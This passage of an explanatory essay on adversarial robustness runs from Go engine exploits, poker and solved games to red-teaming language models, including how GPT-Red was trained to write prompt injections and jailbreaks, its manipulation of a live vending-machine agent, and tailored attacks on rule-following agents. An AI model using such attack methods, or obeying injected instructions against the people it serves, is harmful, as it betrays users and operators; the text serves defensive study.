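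Böhme's *STADS* (2018) offers a way around that last problem by counting something that testing does find. Automated testers feed a program huge numbers of inputs, and each input follows some path through the code. Böhme treats these paths as species. The chance that the next input reveals a new path is roughly the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far. If the tester can recognise a flaw as soon as an input triggers it, the chance of finding a new path is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals the first flaw. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a related estimate of how many species remain unseen. In its simplest form it is f₁² / (2 × f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice.

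Imagine 20 independent training runs against a Go engine, in which 15 adversaries learn one kind of attack, 2 learn another, and the other 3 each learn something unique. Then

chance that the next run finds a new kind ≈ 3 / 20 = 15%

kinds still unseen ≈ 3² / (2 × 1) = 4.5

Böhme tested such estimates on six programs, over a total of 8.2 months of automated testing. They were reasonably accurate even though the testing tool chose new inputs based on earlier ones, which breaks the assumption of random sampling. But those tests involved enormous numbers of inputs, while the Go experiments involve a handful of training runs. The estimates also depend on what someone decides to count as one kind of attack. A human would group Tseng and colleagues' ring attacks into one kind, but KataGo treats them as many. And the estimates cover only flaws that the tester's method can find, so twenty runs of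 victim-play provide no evidence about flaws that victim-play cannot find.

### The strongest claim a failed attack supports

A defensible claim names the engine, the attack and the result, and stops there. For the atari adversary it would read roughly like this:

One run of victim-play with A-MCTS and gray-box access started from an early snapshot of the cyclic adversary. It took 1,401 GPU-days in total, about 5% of the compute used to train the victim. The resulting adversary played with 600 visits per move and won 4% of its games against the repaired engine, which used 4,096.

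This remains true even though another adversary won 59% of its games against the same engine. A good test of such a claim is whether it would still be true if someone published a successful attack tomorrow. The claim "The engine resists cyclic attacks at 4,096 visits" would be false in that case.

A developer could support a stronger claim with more tests. Suppose ten runs, from different starting points and with at least two training methods, all failed against a current KataGo network, while the same procedure, on the same budget, beat the 2022 network and found eight of ten planted weaknesses. The developer could then say that an attacker with these methods and this budget would probably fail, and that the runs would probably have found a weakness like the planted ones. The 31% limit for ten failed runs would still apply, but only to runs like those ten, not to an attacker who did something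 different.

### Does a rising cost of attack count as evidence?

Someone with enough time and money can beat many useful safeguards. On this view, proof is the wrong standard, and a developer should instead ask whether attacks are starting to require more of both.

The Go results give some evidence that repairs can raise the compute needed to exploit an engine. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more compute against the repaired May 2023 network than against the unrepaired one. They thought it plausible that much more training on the kind of positions the attack uses would make KataGo computationally infeasible to exploit. Tseng and colleagues also report that all three of their repairs raised the compute needed to win. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training an exploit takes.

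Kaur adds that a clean result can be strong evidence when the flaw would show up often. In Kaur's example, a harmful output appears in 1% of tests of a risky model and 0.5% of tests of an acceptable one. A clean result on 520 tests is then 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Ordinary blunders in Go are flaws of this kind, since self-play would soon remove one that appeared in one game out of a hundred. The ring weakness is different because it almost never appears unless an opponent tries to produce it.

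It is therefore reasonable to measure the resources an attack requires, and a developer who knows what resources the likely attackers have may need nothing more. But the measured figure is only the least that any attack tried so far has required, and a better method could suddenly lower it.

The results so far also don't show the compute needed for an attack growing beyond attackers' reach. Including the training compute each adversary inherited, it took 2,223 GPU-days to beat the 2022 network, 3,378 to win 47% of games against the May 2023 network, and 3,671 to win 75% against the May 2024 network, all at 4,096 visits. KataGo's own training compute also grew, so these figures are 10%, 13% and 9% of the victim's. That share would have to keep rising for repairs to make attacks infeasible, but it fell between the last two networks.

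The first attacker also uses most of the compute. Once an adversary is public, the next attacker can start from it, as Tseng and colleagues did against the May 2024 network. A person who learns the attack from the adversary's games, as Kellin Pelrine did, needs no training compute.

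## What could prove that no exploit remains?

An engine that nobody could exploit would win every game in which it had the colour that perfect play favours. When KataGo plays itself, Black wins some games and White wins others, so it sometimes loses with the favoured colour. No proof can show that KataGo has no exploit, because the claim is false. Proofs exist for smaller games and for narrower claims about Go.

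### Exact best responses in poker

The usual way to find an exact best response visits every state of the game once. Two-player limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, which would take about ten years to visit at three billion a second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this to about a day without approximation.

The largest speedup came from walking through the game as a spectator sees it, with the bets and shared cards visible and the private hands hidden. At each point, a player may hold any of up to 1,326 hands. The opponent can't see the attacker's hand, so the opponent's strategy doesn't depend on it. The program can therefore look up that strategy once and reuse it for all the attacker's possible hands, which made the calculation an estimated 110 times faster. The program also sorted the hands by strength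 before comparing them and treated equivalent suits as one. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces, which took about 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

Johanson and colleagues then measured bots from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, averaged over the two seats. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and professionals aim to win about 50.

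| Bot | Result against the top-ranked bot | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper (top-ranked) | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

The competition's winner was more than twice as exploitable as two bots it could barely beat. PULPO, which came close to the winner head to head, was almost the most exploitable of the seven. Johanson and colleagues say that an opponent who did not know a bot's complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win this much from it.

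Four years later, researchers computed a strategy for the same game that almost nobody could exploit in practice. Bowling, Burch and colleagues first announced the result in 2015 and describe it in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017). Their algorithm, CFR+, plays against itself and keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more each possible action would have earned than the strategy did. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. With regrets of 3, 1 and −4, for example, it plays the first action 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never. An older version of the algorithm would not try the third action again until it had earned back its 4 points. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so if the third action gains 2 points in the next round and the others stay the same, it immediately plays that action a third of the time.

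The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores. The resulting strategy, Cepheus, loses 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a best response. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved", because nobody could live long enough to detect a loss that small. They imagine someone who knows the best response and plays it without a mistake, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. A single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck could hide an average loss of up to about

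1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

Below that level, the perfect opponent still has at least a 1-in-20 chance of finishing a lifetime of poker behind.

The guarantee comes from the best-response calculation, not from the theory behind the training. The convergence theorem for the older algorithm covers the average of all the strategies it passes through. Bowling and colleagues used the latest strategy instead, because they had observed that its exploitability kept falling towards zero. They had also computed an average strategy, but discarded it when it measured as more exploitable. They could make this choice only because they could measure exploitability exactly, using a calculation they had tested on small games and against independent calculations for simple strategies.

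Cepheus also provides a near-perfect opponent for older bots. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to it than Hyperborean 2008 did (18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 22.5), but the 2009 version was more exploitable. A best response would win 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it and 267 from the 2008 version. The 2009 bot used a technique that improves ordinary play but does not guarantee anything about exploitability.

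Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, too many for this method. Even on the optimistic assumption that fixing the victim's replies left only the square root of that number, checking 10⁸⁵ decision points at three billion a second would take about 10⁶⁸ years, not counting the time KataGo needs to choose each move. The shortcuts used in poker hardly help, because Go has no hidden cards and its board has only a few symmetries.

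### Solved games

Researchers distinguish three levels of solution for games without hidden information. A game is ultra-weakly solved if they know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it, as with Hex on large boards. It is weakly solved if they also have a strategy that secures this result from the starting position. It is strongly solved if they can determine the result for every position that can arise.

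Checkers, with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is weakly solved. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw, and their proof is an explicit strategy that never loses with either colour. They worked backward from the end of the game to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions.

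The forward search could skip most positions in checkers because proving that a player can secure a draw requires considering all of the opponent's moves but only one good reply to each. In the best case, this cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root. Checkers also forces players to capture when they can, which further narrows the choices. The stored part of the proof has about 10 million positions, each recording the result of a search of about 10 million more.

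*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that Othello, a larger game with about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw. Takizawa chose 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares whose results would together settle the game. To prove those results, he used a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program, to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. The program examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all.

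*「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), an article in a Japanese computing magazine, reported that nobody had yet peer-reviewed or replicated the result when it went to press in March 2024. Delorme (2023), Edax's developer, examined and approved the changes to his program in the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)*, and said he was "pretty sure" that its endgame solver was correct after testing it on thousands of positions.

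Both teams argue that an undetected computing error would probably not change the result. Schaeffer and colleagues call the chance that a wrong value 40 moves into the game would do so "vanishingly small". This is less reassuring about the strategy, because a game could still be a draw with perfect play while one wrong value lets an opponent win by steering the game to that position, and an adversary looks for such errors.

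The Othello proof also covers only one player, a program that follows Takizawa's table while more than 36 squares are empty and then lets Edax solve the rest. That program will never lose if the computation is correct, though Takizawa does not guarantee that it will punish an opponent's blunder. To certify another engine, someone would have to follow its choice at each of its turns and try every reply. Those choices could soon lead to positions that the proof skipped, because the proof needed only one good move at each point.

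*Semi-strongly solved* (2024) describes a level of solution between weak and strong that would cover more of these positions. It certifies every position that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly, whatever the other does. This includes the strange positions a perfect engine would face against an adversary, but not positions reached after both players have made mistakes. The paper reports such solutions for Connect Four and 6×6 Othello.

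Takizawa also concludes that a proof can't safely skip positions that look decided, even the most lopsided ones. Much of his computation went into positions where Edax's quick estimate put one side far ahead. Some took very long to solve, and he suspects that the estimate makes large, systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. KataGo's overconfidence against the cyclic adversary is an example of this kind of error.

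### KataGo's 9×9 opening books

For the 9×9 board, KataGo's developers publish opening books that resemble a solution. These are large trees of positions that KataGo has analysed in depth, each with an estimated chance of winning. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) announced a new version about 70% larger than the 2024 one. The great majority of lines rated as draws in the old books remained draws, and the estimates for many inferior moves shifted closer to 0% or 100% as the analysis went deeper.

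Other evaluations changed a lot. Some positions flipped from winning to losing, though all seem relatively deep in the tree. One move that had looked clearly worse became a possible draw, but according to the announcement, it might turn out to be losing again in a larger book. The developer knew of no major opening line that the new analysis had refuted. Readers can find the cause of a disagreement by playing the two books against each other, each taking the side it prefers, until they reach the tactic on which the books differ.

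The main lines survived so much extra analysis that there is strong evidence they are sound. This isn't proof, because most lines in the books stop before the game ends, with an estimate from KataGo instead of a final score. Both versions come from KataGo, so a mistake that its networks share could persist even in larger books. The flipped evaluations show that estimates can look settled and still be wrong. The books also provide little evidence about rings, because the cyclic attack doesn't work on a board that small.

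### A rule that excludes one kind of loss

The rule that stopped the pass attack, by limiting when KataGo may pass, rests on a real proof. A theorem that David Benson published in 1976 tells a program which groups are pass-alive without any search. For Black's stones, the procedure is as follows:

1. List Black's groups and the regions that they enclose. A region is vital to a group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group.
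2. Discard any group with fewer than two vital regions.
3. Discard any region that borders a discarded group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The groups that remain are pass-alive. To capture one, White would have to fill every empty point in two separate regions, which is impossible for the same reason that a group with two eyes is safe. The theorem extends that argument to larger regions and to groups that depend on each other.

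With the rule in place, KataGo can't lose a game by passing too early, whatever the opponent does, and no training run is needed to confirm it. The guarantee covers only that mistake. The rule can also cause a loss, as in the seki positions where KataGo needed to pass and could not.

It also has no effect on the cyclic attack, because the captured rings are not pass-alive. A similar rule could require KataGo to keep defending a ring until Benson's procedure certified it as safe. But most groups in the middle of a game fail that test, including many that a competent player could easily defend. The engine would waste moves on rings that were in no danger, and an opponent could exploit that.

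### Verifying the network

Formal verification proves that a neural network has some property for every input in a specified range. Researchers have done this for small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five numerical inputs and 300 internal units. One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

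For larger networks, certified robustness is more common. It proves that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. In one method, randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁, the runner-up has p₂ and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

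radius = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the inputs. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

For photographs, such a certificate can rule out attacks that use noise too faint to notice. A Go network typically records Black's and White's stones as separate grids of zeros and ones, so recolouring one stone changes two entries by 1. That is a distance of at least √2 ≈ 1.41, which the certificate in the example would not cover. Raising σ to about 1.1 would make the radius large enough if p₁ stayed at 0.9, but noise larger than the difference between a stone and an empty point would probably make the board unreadable.

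Stability under small changes is also the wrong property to certify in Go. One stone can decide whether a large group lives, so a good engine should sometimes change its answer completely. A certificate that KataGo's evaluation is stable near a ring position would not show that the evaluation is correct.

A proof that a strategy has no exploit would have to cover whole games, not just a single decision. At each turn, KataGo runs thousands of network evaluations and chooses a move, and the opponent can then make any legal reply. The proof would also need a precise statement of what KataGo must never do, and for most positions, getting that statement right would require solving the game.

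### Training towards an equilibrium

Some training methods come with a proof that they approach an equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a widely used family of such methods. It keeps a growing population of strategies and repeats three steps:

1. Play the strategies in the population against one another and record the results.
2. Find the equilibrium of the smaller game in which players may use only these strategies.
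3. Train a best response to that equilibrium and add it to the population.

If no response gains anything against the equilibrium of the smaller game, that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium is then an even mixture of the three, and the process stops.

The proof assumes that step 3 finds an exact best response. In a large game, a reinforcement-learning algorithm searches for that response and may miss it. If it failed to find scissors, the process would stop at paper and find no remaining weakness, even though scissors always beats paper. The result would then be as uncertain as that of any other failed attack.

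AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 engine for the video game StarCraft II, built attackers into its training in a similar way. Its league contained main agents, which had to beat everyone, and exploiter agents, which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The main agents then trained against the exploiters. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, but that measures average strength. StarCraft is far too large to compute an exact best response, so the exploiters could show only the weaknesses they found, not that none remained.

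DeepMind built DeepNash for the board game Stratego in 2022. Its training method, regularised Nash dynamics, penalises each player for straying from a reference strategy. The penalty damps the cycling between strategies that can occur in self-play until the players settle on one, which becomes the reference for the next round. The convergence proof covers an idealised version with exact updates, while DeepNash used a neural network and sampled games. DeepNash ranked among the top three players on an online Stratego platform, but the game has around 10⁵³⁵ states, too many for anyone to check how closely it approached an equilibrium.

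*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) addresses the same difficulty more directly, by training a strategy to reduce its own exploitability. An earlier method, exploitability descent, provably converges to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but it needs a best response at every step. *ApproxED* uses a learned response instead. Simply training the strategy and its attacker side by side can fail. In one tiny game, the first player picks a number x, the second picks y, and the first wins xy from the second. At equilibrium both pick zero, but the two learners circle that point forever, because the attacker has to relearn its reply whenever the other player's number changes sign.

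Their first remedy is a network that takes the current strategy as input and returns a reply, so it can retain its answers to strategies it has already faced. The second is an ensemble of attackers that uses the best one at each step. In some games one attacker was always the best and the others stopped learning, so the researchers gave every attacker some training, weighted by its rank. Both remedies did better than earlier methods on a range of test games.

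Training against a learned adversary doesn't prove that no exploit remains, because any such adversary gives only a lower bound on the engine's exploitability. Training can reduce that bound to zero while the true exploitability stays high.

Johanson and colleagues observed a gap of this kind in poker. They trained programs on a simplified version of limit hold'em, where exploitability kept falling throughout training. In the full game, the programs' exploitability fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily. The researchers found this rise only because limit hold'em is small enough for them to compute an exact best response.

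## How is the method used on AI systems before release?

KataGo had been public since 2019 when Wang and colleagues attacked it, so their experiments show only what a test before release could have found. Wang and colleagues conclude that learned attacks may be an important way to uncover flaws that go unnoticed through years of public use.

AI companies now train attackers against their own systems before release, mostly against language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

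### What a test of a Go engine would involve

A developer about to release an engine could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the candidate, including the search, scoring and move-selection settings that users will get.
2. Decide in advance how much compute the attacker may use, what counts as success and what access the attacker has. If the weights will be public, at least one attacker should be able to read them.
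3. Train several adversaries by victim-play from different starting points. Run the same procedure on an older engine with a known flaw to check that it works.
4. Ask a strong player to review the adversaries' wins, which helps to separate real blunders from disputes about scoring.
5. Repair the engine and freeze it again.
6. Retrain the adversaries against the repaired engine, and train at least one new adversary from scratch.
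7. Publish a bounded result that names the engine, the attacks, the compute and the win rates.

The Go experiments give a rough idea of the cost. The table, in V100 GPU-days, assumes three adversaries and one repair.

| Step | Basis for the estimate | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Train three adversaries | 2,223 for the original cyclic adversary | 6,669 |
| Repair the engine | 31 for an average round of the nine-round defence | 31 |
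| Retrain the three adversaries | 1,155 for the retraining against the May 2023 network | 3,465 |
| Total | | 10,165 |

This is about 47% of the compute that Tseng and colleagues estimate was used to train the network Wang and colleagues attacked. A single adversary with one repair and one retraining would take about 3,409 GPU-days, or 16% of that training compute. Almost all of the compute goes into attacking. The total could be much lower for a developer who already has an adversary, since retraining one against the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days.

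For a small project, training an adversary could take more compute than training the engine. KataGo first beat the strong engines ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after 513 GPU-days of training, and an adversary like the cyclic one would have taken more than four times that. An adversary might have needed less compute against that smaller, weaker version of KataGo, but nobody has measured this.

Too small a budget could also miss the flaw entirely, since the cyclic adversary stalled for a few hundred GPU-days before its breakthrough.

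### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, described in July 2026, is the largest published example of a trained attacker for language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company trained the attacker and used it to make a new model, GPT-5.6, harder to attack.

GPT-Red mainly produces prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a model act against the wishes of the people it works for. In a direct injection, the user of a chatbot tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read during a task, such as a web page, an email or a file. GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce content it should refuse.

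GPT-Red may change only one tool result, such as the output of a search, or a small set of unprotected files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace. It can also query the model under attack, called the defender, a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the defender did and the probabilities the defender assigned to its words.

The training works like this:

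1. Pick a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may write and a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender, revise them and submit one final attack.
3. Check that the attack stays within the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue with its task.
5. Reward the attacker if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender if it resists and completes the original task.
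6. Update both models and repeat.

The defenders keep learning, unlike the frozen engine in victim-play. Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker. These attackers did better against the defender they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more likely to keep repeating one kind of attack. The same happened when both sides learned but there was only one defender. Many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, forced the attacker to look for each one's particular weakness.

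In Go, each adversary trained against a single version of KataGo at a time. In the nine-round defence, most adversaries found small variations on the ring attack. Training one adversary against several engines might have produced more variety, but nobody appears to have tried it.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of one of the company's recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues don't give a figure, but they call it the largest documented safety training run.

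### How well GPT-Red attacks

The researchers compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers by reusing scenarios from a 2025 competition in which the humans had written indirect prompt injections. GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

Part of that gap comes from being able to test attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack untested. It did much better when it could query the defender first, and GPT-Red did better still. The defender was also an older model, GPT-5.1, which had not trained against strong automated attackers. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than humans in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack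 that it doesn't consider.

The researchers also tested GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Practising on a simulation was enough preparation for GPT-Red to get the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item and offer it far too cheaply, and cancel another customer's order. Kellin Pelrine similarly learned the ring attack from game records before using it on a server.

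### How OpenAI used GPT-Red to harden a model

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. It sorted a set of attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out entire sets of tasks, including everything involving coding agents. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 failed in different tests.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
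|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0%, after the researchers corrected one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test |

OpenAI reports the first figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others come from Wallace and colleagues. The last row is probably the most informative because it measures how far the defence carries over to attacks and tasks that were not in training. A figure like 0.05% describes one set of attacks and doesn't measure the model's overall resistance.

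Greater robustness is of little use if the model achieves it by refusing more requests. OpenAI says it tested for this and found that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected.

GPT-Red could revise its attacks while it tested GPT-5.6, which made the tests harder than replaying old attacks, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The Go results suggest continuing GPT-Red's training with the finished GPT-5.6 as a defender, because KataGo's first repair also looked sound until Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against the repaired networks. The published results don't include this test.

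Wallace and colleagues report several other limits. GPT-Red has had less training on image attacks, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. Grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some tests. The tests in the competition's scenarios also leave out the protections that surround the model in real products, so attackers look more successful than they would be against those products. The researchers write that robustness "remains far from solved".

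OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't rerun these tests. The company says it uses GPT-Red alongside human and third-party testers, other safeguards and monitoring. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reports a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. That search used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 29,000 GPU-days. This is almost three times the budget in the Go estimate above, and the A100 is faster than the V100.

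### Why generic tests can mislead

A developer without a trained attacker might run a collection of well-known attacks instead. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with an attacker designed for the target, on customer-service agents that must follow company rules, such as those on when a customer may cancel a flight. The tailored attacker was a group of language models with no extra training that studied the relevant rules and planned the conversation around them.

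The main test covered 20 airline requests that the rules forbid, with four attempts at each. The agent was GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Attacker | Success on a single attempt | Success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the company's rules | 70% | 85% |
| Emotional appeals | 50% | 65% |
| Ordinary user who simply asks | 42.5% | 60% |
| Widely known jailbreak prompt | 35% | 50% |

The well-known jailbreak succeeded less often than a plain request. A developer who tested only with that jailbreak would have measured half the success rate of the tailored attacker. Nakash and colleagues warn that generic red-teaming risks "a false sense of safety". GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap between the methods matters more than the individual figures.

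The two columns also show why a success rate needs a number of attempts beside it, just as a win rate in Go needs a number of visits. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts succeeded is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two successes in four attempts, the chance is 50% for one attempt and 1 − 1/6 ≈ 83% for two. Nakash and colleagues tried several simple defences, such as reminding the agent of the relevant rules before each reply. These lowered the success rate for a single attempt, but within four attempts the tailored attacker still succeeded in more than 80% of tasks, averaged over five models.

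The test probably underestimates the risk in one way, because its attacker didn't learn from failed attempts, but may overestimate it in another, because the attacker could read the company's full rules. The test was also small and used simulated customers.

### How language models differ from Go engines

In Go, the rules determine whether an attack won the game, and only the pass attack's wins are disputed. In tests of language models, a program can check some outcomes, such as whether an agent sent a file to the wrong place. But whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model or a classifier.

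Attackers can exploit the automatic check that judges the defender's replies instead of the defender itself. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the defender's instructions banned certain symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in another language, whose characters the check counted as banned. The check scored this as a loss for the defender, but it's hard to call it a failure. This resembles the pass attack, where the win depends on how a program counts the score.

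Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in training in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They argue that attacking a language model isn't a zero-sum game, because an attacker rewarded whenever the defender did badly could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish. In the coin game, an adversary could likewise ruin the score without revealing any weakness.

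Their solution is to reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. The judge also only compares two replies, because language models are unreliable at giving absolute scores. The judge can still be wrong, but comparisons give the attacker less room to exploit its mistakes.

A Go player has at most 362 choices per turn, counting a pass, while a language model may have to read any text, image or file that someone gives it. If a model reads text in pieces drawn from a set of 100,000, a message of only 35 pieces can take 10¹⁷⁵ forms, more than the number of decision points in Go. GPT-Red's rules let the attacker control only one tool result or a few files, which makes the test manageable but leaves out attackers who control more.

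Anyone can keep a copy of a released KataGo network and attack it indefinitely. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can watch for attacks, limit queries, block users and update the model. OpenAI says it continues automated red-teaming after release and reproduces, fixes and retests the jailbreaks people report. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defense for Go, in which the engine keeps learning while attackers learn to beat it. A developer that publishes a language model's weights loses these options, because anyone can then keep a copy and attack it indefinitely, as with KataGo.

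The cyclic adversary won only a few percent of its games against other engines, but attackers trained against language models can transfer much better. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker trained against only one small frozen model, which makes this the closest counterpart to victim-play. The attacker then succeeded in an average of 81.5% of attempts across 12 other models, including much larger commercial ones. The lowest rate for any of these models was 53.5%. A classifier scored the results, so some of the successes may be errors.

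The attacker in that study reads each reply and adjusts its next message, so it can adapt to an unfamiliar target, whereas the Go adversary's search always modeled its opponent as KataGo. Fixed attacks on language models transfer less reliably. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had written for one of nine defenders and tried them on the other eight, where the attacks were often less effective. A developer should therefore give attackers access to the release candidate, since attacks collected from other models may miss its weaknesses.

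### What Go suggests about language models

Tseng and colleagues see Go as one of the easiest places to make an AI system robust. KataGo plays far better than any human, its opponents have few legal moves, and playing well against attackers doesn't conflict in principle with playing well in general. The ring attack is also simple enough to explain to a novice. They argue that if three repairs failed under these conditions, robustness will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended uses.

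Go engines may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. KataGo learned mainly from self-play, whereas language models learn from text written by a huge number of people, and developers then train them against many kinds of attack. One blunder can also lose a Go game that the engine would otherwise have won, while a language model may have a chance to notice a suspicious instruction before it acts.

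The evidence from language models doesn't support the reassuring version of this second reading, that only game engines have weaknesses like KataGo's. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. Self-play can't be the whole explanation even in Go, since Ju and colleagues' network misjudged rings without it.

It is much less clear whether repairs work better for language models. GPT-5.6 trained on a wider variety of attacks than KataGo did, and it resisted many that it had not seen in training. But KataGo's repairs held against old adversaries and failed against new ones. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6, with a budget similar to GPT-Red's, would most directly test whether the same happens with language models.
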